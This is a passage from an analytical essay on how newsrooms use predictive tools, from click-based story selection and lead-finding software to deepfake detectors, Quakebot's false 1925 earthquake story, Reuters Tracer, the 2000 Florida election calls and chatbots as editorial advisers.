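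The algorithm had an advantage that doesn't carry over to an editor's dashboard, because it could show football to one reader and tax policy to another, while the editors had to choose one story for everyone. If 60 of 100 readers would click only on the football story and the other 40 only on the tax story, an editor who correctly picks football gets 60 clicks. An algorithm that knows each reader's taste gets 100, without being any better at judging which story is more popular. A dashboard that recommends a single lead story has to predict average taste, and the researchers found that editors did this better than the algorithm when the algorithm had little data.

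The experiment tested one algorithm, more than eight years ago. A newer system that can interpret the text of a breaking story should depend less on past clicks, so it might start to outperform the editors before a reader's tenth visit, and its performance might drop less on big news days. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with such a system.

Readers who received the algorithm's personalised choices also went on to read a narrower range of subjects. *The Editor vs. The Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2019) reports that people associated with more extreme political views and lower digital literacy engaged more with the recommendations. The evidence on politics came from how readers' regions had voted, so it describes regions better than individuals.

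### Why clicks can't settle news value

In the experiment, the algorithm outperformed the editors at getting clicks, which was its purpose but only one of theirs. An editor who used the slot for a guide to a new pension law, because people needed to know about it, could get fewer clicks than the algorithm and still have made the choice she wanted.

A click records that someone already on the site wanted to open a story after seeing its headline, but before knowing what the story contained. It doesn't measure any benefit to people who never open the story. Suppose a newspaper reveals that a council is about to sell land for far less than it is worth. Only 900 people read the report, but one of them is an auditor who stops the sale, and all 60,000 households in the city benefit. On the same day, 40,000 people read about a celebrity divorce, so an accurate forecast of clicks would rank the divorce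 first.

Predictions also put subjects that the newspaper has neglected at a disadvantage. If it has never reported on prisons, it has no click data for prison stories, and the people who care most about prisons probably get their news elsewhere. A system trained on the site's existing audience may correctly predict that few of those readers would click on a prison story, but it can't show how many new readers regular coverage would attract.

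Editors should still pay attention to clicks, because a report can only inform people who open it. A low figure for an important story may be a good reason to rewrite the headline or move the story up the page. But an editor also has to decide how many readers she is willing to give up for a more important story, and that depends on the newspaper's purpose. With a better forecast, she can estimate more accurately how many readers she would lose, but she still has to judge whether the story is important enough to justify losing them.

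### What journalists did with the leads

Trials of lead-finding tools show how scores affect attention. In *Towards Understanding and Supporting Journalistic Practices Using Semi-Automated News Discovery Tools*, Diakopoulos, Trielli and Lee (2021) gave eight professional journalists a tool called Algorithm Tips for eight weeks. It searched American government websites for documents about algorithms that officials use, such as those that assess defendants before trial. Each week a journalism student evaluated 40 documents, about 5 percent of the total, and prepared leads from them. Of the 40, 35 were chosen by relevance score and five at random. Online workers also rated the leads from 1 to 5 for controversy, surprise, negative effects on society and the number of people affected.

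The journalists used these ratings in different ways. One looked closely at a lead only if its rating for controversy was above four. Another read the description first and went back to a lead that had seemed dull if its ratings were high. The first method saves more time but carries a greater risk of omission errors, since the reporter may never consider a lead rated 3.5. With the second method, the reporter already has an opinion to compare with the rating.

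Other participants gave the ratings little weight. One relied heavily on the workers' written explanations at first, but stopped finding them valuable after deciding that the workers "weren't actually, like, really thinking deeply about this stuff". Several said they wanted to be the final judge of what was newsworthy.

Diakopoulos and colleagues did not measure whether the tool led to more or different published stories. Several participants said that other projects or commitments had made it hard to start an investigation during the trial. One opened some of the original documents but found them too long to assess. After the tool finds a promising document, someone still has to read it, request records and call the people involved. Running the tool also cost about $800 a month, mostly for labour.

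*Understanding Practices around Computational News Discovery Tools* describes interviews with eleven science journalists who each spent about an hour with a prototype that used the crowd-trained newsworthiness score. The journalists concentrated on the highest-ranked papers, and some set a minimum score to avoid wasting time. Small differences between scores hardly mattered to them. One said every paper on the first page would get equal attention, so for that journalist the page break worked as an unintended threshold.

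The journalists' responses to the scores differed clearly with experience. Three with more than ten years in the profession initially paid little attention to the newsworthiness score because they trusted their own sense of what would sell. Two newcomers, whose recent pitches editors had rejected as too niche, hoped to learn from the scores. They were most interested in one that estimated how well a paper suited a particular publication. The system calculates this score by averaging the paper's similarity to the most similar tenth of the publication's past stories. The score helps freelancers avoid hopeless pitches, but it also favours subjects that the publication already covers. The researchers expected the best pitches to be related to past stories but not too close to them. A newcomer who aimed only for the highest score would learn to repeat what editors had already bought.

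Predictions may have their most lasting effect on reporters who have used scores since their first week. Veterans can compare a score with years of past stories, but these newer reporters may never learn to judge newsworthiness on their own. Their newsrooms would then lose an independent check on the tool. This is conjecture, since one-hour interviews can't show how people's judgement develops.

One journalist became more confident in the tool after looking at low-ranked papers, because they seemed to be about technical details of little public interest. This check is sensible but weak, because if one low-ranked paper in fifty were worth a story, someone who opened ten would find no story about 82 percent of the time.

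Software such as ClaimBuster scans news, speeches and social media for politicians' claims and forwards them to fact-checkers, but sometimes very few of these leads result in a fact-check. At the Washington Post, alerts of this kind brought 15 leads a day and about one extra fact-check a month, or roughly one for every 450 leads. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long the leads take to review. If a fact-checker skims each day's list in two minutes, the extra fact-check takes about an hour of searching, which is reasonable. If she spends five minutes on each lead, it takes more than 37 hours.

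None of these trials measured automation bias, but they show that some journalists rely on a score to choose what they read, while others ignore the score or use it to question their first impression.

### Whether audience figures change selection

Editors see audience figures for published stories far more often than they see newsworthiness scores, so the effect of those figures is easier to study. In *Beaten by Chartbeat?* (2020), Lamot and Van Aelst report an experiment in which audience figures affected how journalists ranked headlines for a news site. An experiment can separate the effect of the figures from the appeal of the stories more easily than observation in a newsroom can. But ranking headlines for researchers has no consequences, and editors at work may feel more pressure to follow the figures or more responsibility to resist them. A change in the ranking also doesn't show that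 the journalists chose badly, since the figures may have corrected a mistaken idea of what readers wanted.

*Clicks and Editorial Decisions*, by Sen and Yildirim, found that stories at a large Indian newspaper received more follow-up coverage when they got more clicks early on. This could be because important stories attract both readers and reporters. To test whether the clicks themselves affected coverage, the researchers used changes in rainfall and electricity supply, which affect how many people read news online but have no obvious connection with a story's importance. The extra clicks seemed to lead to extra coverage.

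The two studies support each other because they have different weaknesses. The ranking experiment isolates the effect of the figures in an artificial task, while the Indian study is based on real decisions but depends on the assumption that weather and power cuts affect coverage only through clicks. That assumption would fail if, for example, a storm damaged a town and also kept its residents offline.

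### How promotion produces its own evidence

Once clicks influence placement and follow-up coverage, they no longer measure interest independently. Imagine a homepage with a story about a film star at the top and one about hospital waiting times further down:

| Story | People who see the headline | Share who click | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film star | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 |
| Hospital waiting times | 20,000 | 8% | 1,600 |

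The hospital story appeals more to the people who see it, but the film-star story gets three times as many clicks. A system trained on total clicks would recommend the next film-star story for the top of the page, where it would again get thousands of clicks, and each day's figures would appear to confirm the recommendation. If the newsroom also orders follow-ups to popular stories, the system will soon have many examples of successful film-star stories and few examples of hospital stories.

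Dividing clicks by views solves the problem in this example, since 8 percent is more than 5. It works less well on a real page, where people are more likely to click on any headline an editor places at the top. A more reliable method is to swap the stories for a small random group of readers. If 5,000 people saw the hospital story at the top and 8 percent of them clicked, it would get 400 clicks, compared with 250 for the film star story among another 5,000. A large site could run this test in a morning. The German researchers likewise assigned readers at random to different versions of the homepage.

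The feedback loop is slower for tools that rank documents, because developers may retrain them only occasionally. It is also harder to notice, because editors rarely open low-ranked documents, whereas they can still see stories placed low on the homepage.

Including a few random documents would also help. Algorithm Tips included five a week, or 260 a year. If one in fifty of the documents that a ranking left out were newsworthy, a random sample of 260 of those documents would include about five newsworthy ones. The developers could add these to the training data, and the newsroom would have a rough idea of how much it was missing.

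### Identical leads and wider coverage

Several science journalists worried about what would happen if everyone used the same tool. One asked how to get a story first when "20 or 30 other journalists" saw the same information. Another expected reporters to avoid the suggested angles because they would assume competitors were using them. The tool could therefore lead some newsrooms to publish identical stories and others to abandon good ones.

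The effect on the public differs from the effect on each newsroom. Suppose that 20 newsrooms monitor the same 400 documents, of which 8 are newsworthy, and that each newsroom has time to read 10. Without a tool they choose at random. With a shared tool they all read the same top 10, a quarter of which are newsworthy on average:

| | Documents read by at least one newsroom | Stories found per newsroom | Different stories found in total |
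|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | about 159 | 0.2 | about 3.2 |
| Same ranked list | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In this example, every newsroom that adopts the tool finds more than twelve times as many stories, but the public gets slightly fewer different stories because 20 newsrooms have found the same ones. Real reporters don't choose documents at random, and they already duplicate each other's work, so the example exaggerates how much variety a tool might remove. The example also doesn't apply to a newspaper such as iTromsø if no other newspaper is searching its local archives. The risk is greatest when many reporters use the same product to monitor the same national or scientific source.

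Journalists can respond by reading different parts of the list. Two participants in the science study looked for papers with middling scores, hoping to find what one called "hidden gems that others have missed". Newsrooms could also divide a list and share what they find. The researchers point out that the Associated Press grew out of a similar decision to share resources. In the invented example, 20 newsrooms could read the top 200 documents between them and would probably find most of the 8 stories.

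Identical leads can also make competition between reporters fairer. One journalist said that suggested angles would have a levelling effect, because they show the importance of an obscure paper to reporters who lack the skill to spot it. When several reporters independently examine the same scientific claim, one reporter's mistake is also less likely to mislead readers.

The argument that predictive tools widen coverage depends on coverage already being narrow. Nishal and Diakopoulos cite a study of papers published in 1990, which found that only 66 of 508,795 appeared in Time magazine or on NBC News. Science reporters find much of what they cover through people they know or through press releases, which favour prestigious institutions and journals. One of the journalists they later interviewed said that many preprints get coverage only because a source emailed them to a reporter. A ranking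 of every paper on a preprint server has its own biases, but it also scores papers from universities with no press office. A participant described such a tool as "differently biased" from existing filters, which is a good argument for using it alongside them.

Participants in the Algorithm Tips trial said that the tool had broadened their idea of how governments use algorithms, which could lead to stories that no single document would have prompted. The Atlanta investigation of doctors is stronger evidence that such tools can lead to new stories, because it became a national story that the reporters might not have attempted without their classifier.

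To show that a tool widens a newsroom's coverage in general, researchers would need to compare the subjects and places the newsroom reported on before and after adopting it, and preferably also track similar newsrooms that didn't adopt it. In the interviews, journalists mostly described what they expected, and their expectations were modest. One said he would check the prototype every week if it gave him two stories a year.

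## Publishing on the strength of a prediction

A 25 percent chance of a story can be enough to justify opening a document, but an editor may want to be 95 percent sure before publishing. A reporter who follows up a worthless lead loses an hour or two, and the public never hears of it. A published false report reaches readers at once, other outlets may repeat it, and the correction won't reach everyone who saw the original.

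Holding back can also harm the public, which loses evidence of a crime if a newsroom dismisses a genuine video of a soldier shooting a prisoner. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, warns of the "liar's dividend", meaning that people caught on a genuine recording can deny it more plausibly once everyone knows how easy recordings are to fake.

### Authenticity scores

For "Dungeons & Deepfakes", a study presented at the computing conference CHI 2024, researchers at the University of Mississippi and the Rochester Institute of Technology asked 24 American journalists to role-play invented breaking-news scenarios. In each scenario, they had to decide how to verify a video and whether to publish. They could use DeFake, a deepfake detector the researchers had built for journalists. In South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*, a reporter who tried the game early on describes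 playing over Zoom with Saniat Sohrawardi, one of the researchers, and having to vet a claim that would have been major news if true.

*Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (University of Mississippi, 2024) reports that the journalists in the study generally began with traditional methods, such as contacting sources they already knew. They tended to turn to a deepfake detector when those methods stalled or time ran short. They checked more thoroughly when a video could have a large social or political impact, as recommended under the publication threshold. A few relied too much on the detector, especially when its result matched their first impression.

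The university's account includes no figures on how often the detector contradicted a source or a document, or on which one the journalists then believed. But the pattern it reports is worrying, because a journalist and a detector may be responding to the same flaw in a video. Sohrawardi says heavy compression and poor lighting can make the tool inaccurate. If compression blurs a speaker's mouth, a genuine video may look fake to the journalist and the detector may also label it fake, so she may not make the phone call that would have settled the question.

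With 24 participants, the study can show that over-reliance happens but not how common it is. If "a few" means three, the true rate among similar journalists could be from about 3 to 32 percent. All the participants had access to the detector, so there was no comparison group without it. They may have been more careless than usual because their reputations didn't depend on the outcome, or more careful because researchers were watching. Although the researchers had built a detector themselves, they advised against releasing such tools until journalists better understand their limitations.

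Mistrust can also be a problem, as in the experiments on algorithm aversion. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* that the limitations of detection tools often leave users distrusting the tools and confused about what is real.

### How often detectors are wrong

Deepfake detectors make different mistakes depending on the kind of tool and the material, so no single error rate describes them all. In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) had professional investigators test six such tools on authentic, tampered and AI-generated images without knowing which were which. Forensic tools, which look for traces of editing, caught most of the fakes but also flagged many genuine images. AI classifiers flagged few genuine images but missed more fakes. The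 human evaluators did better than every tool.

The two kinds of tool therefore suit different questions. In an invented example, 20 of 100 images are fake. The forensic tool flags 90 percent of the fakes and 40 percent of the genuine images, while the classifier flags 60 percent of the fakes and 5 percent of the genuine images.

| | Forensic tool | AI classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged, out of 20 | 18 | 12 |
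| Genuine images flagged, out of 80 | 32 | 4 |
| Share of flagged images that are fake | 36% | 75% |
| Share of unflagged images that are genuine | 96% | 90% |

A flag from the classifier is a good reason to distrust an image, but a flag from the forensic tool is a weak one because most of the images it flags are genuine. An editor who wants to publish cares most about the last row, where the forensic tool does better. If she needs to be 95 percent sure that an image is genuine, only the forensic tool's unflagged images qualify, and only by a small margin.

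Even that reassurance weakens when fakes become more common. During a war or a disputed election, half of the images reaching the desk might be fake. The same forensic tool would then leave 30 genuine images and 5 fakes unflagged. Only 86 percent of the unflagged images would be genuine, but the tool's interface would look the same as before.

Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection Technology in 2025* (2025) explains that detectors also struggle with material from generation methods that were not in their training data. It quotes a 2023 paper as saying that audio detectors' ability to generalise "is still poor". Developers of video detectors have looked for inconsistent colours, movements that break the laws of physics and clues in a file's metadata, among other things, but have had difficulty combining these approaches into one reliable tool.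 As new generation methods appear, an error rate that a newsroom measured in spring may be out of date by autumn, and probably too low.

Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* points out that reporters often can't explain a detector's confidence rating to their audience. Audiences want to know whether an image is genuine, not how confident a program is. A newspaper that publishes a video because "the software gave it 92 percent" will struggle to explain the other 8 percent. The decision is much easier to defend if a reporter spoke to the woman who filmed the video and matched the buildings in it to a map.

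*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* reports that newsrooms combine the detector's score with other evidence. They look for the first account to post the material and for signs of coordinated sharing, compare the sound with the lip movements and lighting, and check the claim against independent information about the event. Some files also carry provenance data, a signed record of the file's origin and edits. The best-known standard, C2PA, lets a camera attach this record when it takes a picture.

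Provenance data is a different kind of evidence from a detector's result because it concerns the file's history rather than its appearance. It is difficult to implement, since every program that handles the file has to preserve the record. As long as most genuine videos lack such a record, an editor can infer almost nothing from its absence.

### The earthquake from 1925

On 21 June 2017, the United States Geological Survey (USGS) emailed news organisations an automated alert about a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara, California. The earthquake had happened in 1925. Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017) recounts that a seismologist had told the agency its database gave the wrong location for the earthquake. When researchers at the California Institute of Technology corrected the record, the USGS software sent an alert as if the earthquake had just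 occurred.

The Los Angeles Times used a program, Quakebot, to write stories from USGS alerts. Quakebot wrote a story from a false alert, and the newspaper published it. An automated tweet also announced a 6.8 earthquake in Isla Vista, according to the newspaper's correction, which TheWrap's *Fake California Earthquake Alert Sends Twitter Into a Tizzy* (2017) reproduces. The USGS soon announced on Twitter that the alert was false. But Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday by mistake* (2017) reports that subscribers waited about an hour for a second email correcting the first.

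A spokesperson told iMediaEthics (2017) that an editor reviews every Quakebot post before publication, and that the posts rely on the USGS as their only source. If an editor did review this one, she probably missed the error because she compared the draft only with the USGS alert. The program had built the draft from that alert, so the two matched, and a check for accurate copying would not have revealed the error.

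Nobody checked the alert against the calendar or any outside evidence before publishing the story. The alert was dated 29 June 2025, eight years in the future. Few other news organisations reacted to it, which *California earthquake alarm sounded* (2017) attributes to the date, so the check was easy enough for other newsrooms to make. The journalists could also have considered whether they had felt any shaking. Millions of people would have felt an earthquake of that size, but the Los Angeles station KABC headlined its report "did you feel it? Neither did we" (Sheppard, 2017, *A 6.8 quake in Santa Barbara*). Publishing the story was a commission error, since better evidence was available within seconds.

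Quakebot's good record may have made the story seem safer to publish than it was. The newspaper had used the program since 2014 and had reported hundreds of earthquakes with it (Gizmodo, 2017), but nearly all of them must have been much smaller. CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* says that false alarms from the alert service are fairly common but rarely involve such a large earthquake in such a populated area. Real earthquakes like that are rare too. If the service sent one true and one false alert of this kind every 40 years, such an alert would have only an even chance of being true, however many small earthquakes Quakebot had reported correctly.

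A short delay would also have done the newspaper little harm. People near Santa Barbara would already have known about a real earthquake, and an editor would have needed less than a minute to check the date or ask a colleague whether the building had moved. A program could have checked the date even faster and held back any alert whose stated time was more than an hour from the present.

### Reuters Tracer's two scores

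Quakebot had no way to estimate whether an alert was true, because its designers treated the USGS as authoritative. Researchers at Thomson Reuters couldn't treat Twitter that way when they built a system to find breaking news there. *Reuters Tracer* (Liu, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2017) describes how the system processed about 12 million tweets a day, grouped those on the same subject into clusters, and scored each cluster separately for newsworthiness and veracity.

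The two scores have to be separate because a false story can be extremely newsworthy. Tracer's newsworthiness score depends partly on the number of tweets in a cluster, measured as log(number of tweets)/log(500) and capped at 1. A rumour with 3 tweets scores 0.18 on this component. At 500 tweets it scores 1, even if nobody has produced new evidence for it.

To estimate whether a story is true, the system imitates some of a reporter's checks. It searches for the earliest tweet or the web page behind a cluster and assesses whether that source is credible. As the cluster grows, it also searches for people who question the story or call it a hoax. Journalists see the result as coloured dots. Four or five green dots mean the story is probably true, three yellow dots mean it is suspicious, and one or two red dots mean it is probably false.

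Liu and colleagues report a precision of 98 percent for stories that Tracer rated both newsworthy and true when the cluster had only three tweets. But about 99 percent of the newsworthy stories in their sample were true, so an editor who believed all of them would have done just as well. The score was more useful for stories of mostly local interest. Of those, 91 percent were true, and Tracer's precision was 96 percent, so following the score would have cut the share of false stories from 9 to 4 percent.

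Tracer was less reliable at identifying falsehoods. When it labelled a new cluster a rumour, it was right 63 percent of the time, so more than a third of these warnings concerned true stories. In a test on well-known fake stories from the 2016 presidential campaign, it flagged only about 65 to 75 percent of the clusters about them. Verified Twitter accounts sometimes spread these stories, which made their sources look credible.

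Journalists used Tracer to find leads, but Thomson Reuters also used it to send about 101 disaster headlines a day directly to financial clients, with no human involved. The paper lists topic, recency, likely impact and a precise location as the criteria for this feed, and doesn't mention a minimum veracity score. If 2 percent of the headlines were false, clients would receive about two false ones a day. A trader who knows this may still want the feed because she can treat each headline as a lead, whereas a newspaper reader would expect someone to have checked the news before publication.

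One headline in the feed, which began "Awaiting verification", reported an explosion at a SpaceX site in Florida eight minutes before the first Reuters alert. Tracer was 23 minutes ahead on a fire at a Chicago airport and three minutes ahead on a shooting in an Istanbul nightclub. Reuters journalists may have spent some of those minutes confirming the reports, so the comparison doesn't show that software could have done the same job faster.

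Tracer also discarded events more than 12 hours old, a kind of check that Quakebot lacked. But a rule that excludes only old events might not have stopped the Santa Barbara story, because the false alert was dated in the future.

### Florida on election night 2000

To project election winners in 2000, five American television networks (ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC) and the Associated Press (AP) shared the cost of one data supplier, Voter News Service (VNS). In Florida, VNS sampled 120 of the state's 5,885 precincts and interviewed voters leaving the polls in 45 of them. It added actual votes as precincts reported them. Its models compared the results with a past election in the same places and projected them to the whole state.

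Konner's *The Case for Caution* explains that each network then had analysts at a decision desk (CNN and CBS shared one) who studied the VNS figures and decided whether to call the race. The desks accepted a risk of about one wrong call in 200. The actual record was better, with six errors in roughly 2,000 races. But most of those races weren't close, and Florida's was extremely close. If all six errors had occurred among 100 close races, the error rate in close races would have been 6 percent.

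NBC and its cable channel MSNBC called Florida for Al Gore, the Democrat, at 7:49 p.m. Eastern time, according to FAIR, a media watchdog. CNN, Fox and CBS followed within 13 minutes, and ABC did so at 8:02. Polls in the west of the state, which is in a different time zone, were open until 8. *How They Blew It* (Shepard, 2001) reports that many analysts thought Gore was winning easily, though some distrusted the VNS models.

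Several errors in the data favoured Gore. The exit poll in Tampa overstated his vote by 16 percent, and the one in Miami also had a large error. The model used only one past race for comparison, the 1998 election for governor, which proved a poor guide. VNS had also expected absentee ballots to make up 7.5 percent of the vote and to be 15.3 points more Republican than the votes cast on the day, but they made up 12 percent and were 23.7 points more Republican. Multiplying each share by its difference gives a Republican gain of 2.8 points statewide instead of the expected 1.1, so this error alone understated support for George W. Bush by about 1.7 points. The final margin was 537 votes out of almost six million, or less than a hundredth of a point.

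Four minutes before NBC's call, Bush led by 6 percent with 4 percent of the vote counted. A count that early is weak evidence against a call, since the first precincts to report may be unusual, but it was a reason to wait. The networks withdrew the call at around 10 p.m.

Shortly after 2 a.m., Fox called Florida for Bush, and with it the presidency. Someone in CNN's control room shouted that MSNBC had called it too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *TV News Badly Embarrassed by Bad Calls*, executives bent over their screens of projection data, and CNN's political director then made the same call, a minute after MSNBC. Next TV reports that there had been alarm at CBS earlier that evening when a rival called a state first, although the president of CBS News had just said he wanted to get it right first.

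By this stage the analysts were using mostly counted votes, and their question was whether Gore could still catch up. If a candidate trails by *m* votes and *N* remain to be counted, then, ignoring minor candidates, he needs a share of the remaining votes greater than

1/2 + *m*/(2*N*).

Suppose a candidate trails by 30,000 votes with 400,000 left to count. He needs 53.75 percent of them, which is quite possible. But if the data wrongly show a deficit of 50,000 with only 200,000 votes left, he appears to need 62.5 percent, and the race looks finished. Both kinds of error occurred in Florida, where a faulty memory card in Volusia County exaggerated Bush's lead and VNS badly miscalculated how many votes were still to come.

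VNS didn't call the state for Bush, because its staff knew about the errors earlier in the evening. The AP didn't either, and its own count differed from that of VNS, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Blame TV Networks for Election 'Debacle'*. The networks retracted the call at around 4 a.m. By then Gore had conceded to Bush and withdrawn his concession, a reversal that Time's *Election 2000* (2000) attributes to the networks' blunders.

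### The review for CNN

CNN asked three outsiders to find out what had gone wrong: Joan Konner, a former dean of Columbia's journalism school; James Risser, a former newspaper bureau chief; and the political commentator Ben Wattenberg. They blamed dependence on a single source, flawed polling and models, overconfidence, and the pressure to be first. Konner told a congressional hearing that rival desks analysing the same data at the same moment created a "speed trap" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Election Night Coverage by the Networks*, 2001). Before calling Florida for Bush, the networks could have checked the AP's count and the state's official returns, but they did neither.

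CNN's decision team denied that time pressure had caused the errors. The reviewers rejected this, partly because the networks' calls had come so close together. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because desks that receive identical data at the same moment would make nearly simultaneous calls even if nobody was hurrying. It is better evidence that VNS and the AP had reasons to doubt the result and held back. Tom Johnson, then head of CNN's news group, also admitted that the competitive drive to be first had "played a powerful role". The reviewers found no evidence for the charge that the networks had favoured one candidate.

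After the 2000 election, CNN was advised to stop using exit polls and sample precincts to call states, rely on counted votes, wait until all of a state's polls had closed, and consult every available source first. These rules would have prevented the call of Florida for Gore. It is less clear that they would have prevented the call for Bush, which already rested largely on counted votes, because some of those counts were wrong. Only the advice to consult other sources deals directly with that error.

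### Calling races since then

CNN promised not to project a winner until all of a state's polls had closed, and not to use exit polls to call close races. The second promise can fail when an exit poll overstates one candidate's support so much that a close race looks one-sided, as Florida's did. A desk needs other evidence, such as polls taken before election day, to recognise that the race is close.

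CNN kept using sample precincts against the reviewers' advice and decided to spend millions of dollars on its own sample in close states, Bauder reported for the AP. This gave CNN data that its rivals didn't have. The networks and the AP closed VNS in January 2003. Smolkin writes that on election night in 2004, journalists privately studied misleading exit polls that showed John Kerry ahead in Florida and Ohio, but the networks kept the figures off the air.

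The next national election for decision desks is the US midterms on 3 November 2026. Much of their preparation concerns ballots that officials count late. In an interview with The Contrarian (2026), Zachary Donnini, head of data science at the election-data organisation VoteHub, described contacting California's counties in the week before the state's primary and examining state files on the ballots. His team correctly predicted that late-counted ballots would come from younger and more Democratic voters.

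Donnini compares California, which counts about half of its votes on election night, with New Jersey, which counts about 92 percent. Suppose a candidate is 10 points behind when the night's counting ends. In California he needs just over 55 percent of the remaining votes, so the race is open. In New Jersey his deficit is larger than the number of votes left, so he has lost. Viewers who don't know that the same lead can be safe in one state and not in another may suspect fraud when a 10-point lead vanishes.

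On the morning after the primary, Donnini said the Los Angeles mayoral race was close but leaned towards Spencer Pratt. Late ballots shifted the count more than he had expected, and Nithya Raman won fairly easily. He had nothing to retract because he had described only a leaning. A network that had called the race on the same evidence would have made the same mistake as networks did in 2000.

### Many reports from one source

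At 8:05 p.m. on election night, every network was giving Florida to Gore. All five relied on the same data, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. Suppose that a shared data supplier is badly wrong 2 percent of the time, misleading every desk that uses it, and that each desk also makes a mistake of its own 1 percent of the time. Any one call then has about a 3 percent chance of being wrong. Five networks with separate data and the same individual error rate would all be wrong together about once in 40 million calls. With the shared supplier, they are all wrong 2 percent of the time, and adding more networks doesn't lower that rate.

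The desks were in a similar position when they looked at each other's calls. A rival's call is some evidence, since its analysts may have noticed something useful in the data, but it can't reveal an error in data that everyone shares. MSNBC's call therefore gave CNN much less reason to follow than it would have if MSNBC had been counting votes itself. The AP was counting votes itself, so the fact that it had not called the race was a good reason for doubt. But this is easy to overlook in a control room where someone is shouting that a rival has made a call.

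A confirmation is useful only if an editor would probably not have received it had the report been false. The Quakebot story does not confirm the alert, because the program would have written the same story from any false alert. A story from a second newsroom's program that used the same email would not confirm it either, for the same reason. A colleague in Santa Barbara who felt the ground shake could confirm the alert, since she would have felt nothing if it was wrong.

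The number of accounts that have posted a video is not evidence that it is authentic if they all copied it from one place, so verification desks look for the first post. Tracer automates part of that work by searching for the earliest tweet. Two detectors trained on the same examples may also miss the same new kind of fake. Agreement between a forensic tool and an AI classifier is probably stronger evidence than agreement between two classifiers, since Rettinger and colleagues found that forensic tools and classifiers tend to make opposite mistakes. But both tools analyse the same file, so a second video of the event, filmed from across the street, would provide more independent evidence.

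Sometimes a prediction already includes the evidence an editor might check it against. VoteHub's election forecasts use prices from prediction markets, where people bet on the results, because VoteHub thinks the prices summarise what informed people expect. Donnini says his team does this cautiously. But an editor who sees that VoteHub and the betting markets favour the same candidate should remember that the forecast is partly based on the market prices, and that the bettors may have read the forecast.

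Independent evidence can be expensive. The networks formed their pool to save money, and VNS still cost about $35 million. Pooling also had a statistical advantage, because one large sample has less random error than several small ones. If five networks had each sampled a fifth as many precincts, the random error in each sample would have been about 2.2 times as large. But pooling couldn't reduce the chance of a mistake that affected everything at once, such as using the wrong past election in the model. A second source can catch such a mistake even if it is smaller. The AP was already running one in Florida, and the networks, as AP subscribers, could have checked it before they called the presidency.

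## Language models as editorial advisers

An editor can paste a draft into ChatGPT or Claude, ask "should we run this?", and within seconds get a yes or no followed by several paragraphs of reasons. This answer is also a predictive recommendation, because it depends on guesses about whether the story is true and how people will respond to it. But it lacks most of the information an editor needs to judge a predictive score.

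### How a verdict differs from a score

The Atlanta classifier estimated only whether a reporter would tag a document as interesting. An editor who asks a language model "Should we run this?" is asking at least four questions: whether the story is true, whether it matters, whether people will read it, and whether it could get the newspaper sued. A "yes" might answer any of them, so if the story turns out to be important but false, people can argue about whether the advice was wrong, and nobody can measure how often such advice is wrong.

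General tests of chatbots don't show how reliable they are as editorial advisers. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) describes two tests of chatbots' answers about the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in almost 40 percent of answers, while a non-profit organisation found a clear factual error in 5.1 percent. The two used different questions and probably different definitions of an error. Most of those questions had correct answers, such as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot, which one chatbot gave as a week later than it was. An editor asking for a news judgement, which may have no single correct answer, has even less evidence of how reliable the response is.

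The wording of the question also matters. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, describes a study that told two models to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 races. Grok picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and OpenAI's GPT picked the Democrat in 97 percent. They agreed in fewer than one race in ten. Princeton researchers had people ask for voting advice in their own ChatGPT accounts without forbidding it to hedge. ChatGPT named a better match in only 2 of 576 answers before the election and 34 of 616 afterwards, according to CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). OpenAI objected that the forced-choice study used a developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Still,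 an editor who demands a one-word answer will usually get one, and she won't learn from it that another model would have given the opposite answer.

Language models have advantages as advisers. They can point out that a draft quotes only one side, even when the newsroom has no past data on the subject. They can also produce usable probabilities, as GPT-4o did in the true-or-false experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, but that experiment used a fixed question, and the researchers had known answers to check the probabilities against.

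### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

A model can sound equally sure whether it is right or wrong. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its answers, so at least 119 wrong answers came with no warning. The models have improved since then, and identifying an article isn't the same as judging one, but journalists do need to identify articles.

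A general disclaimer doesn't solve the problem. In late October 2026 the American journalist Sharyl Attkisson asked Grok to predict the midterms and published the answer in her newsletter. It began with a disclaimer that it was "pure speculation", then gave a winner and a vote share for each of eight close Senate races (Attkisson 2026, *AI*). Seven of the races had a clear result by the day after the election, and Grok had picked the winner in five of them. Its widest predicted margin was in Kansas, where it had the Republican winning by 53 to 47, but he lost by about five points. One miss proves little, but a reader who took a wider margin as a sign of greater confidence would have trusted the Kansas prediction most.

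Human advisers are overconfident too. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Pundits Humiliated as Bold Poll Predictions Implode* recounts how the commentator Clay Travis boasted of his record in 2024 and then got most of his Senate predictions wrong. An editor may know which of her colleagues always sound certain, and discount what they say. It is harder to learn this about a model that its developer replaces every few months.

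An editor might try to test a model's confidence by asking several others. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, the newsletter writer David Wheeler (2026) asked ten chatbots which party would win each chamber of Congress, and told them to read the polls, the betting markets and his own forecast first. All ten chose the Democrats for both chambers. Without those sources, six of the ten said the Republicans would keep the Senate. The unanimous answer proved correct, but the ten answers were close to being one opinion, because the chatbots had read much the same websites.

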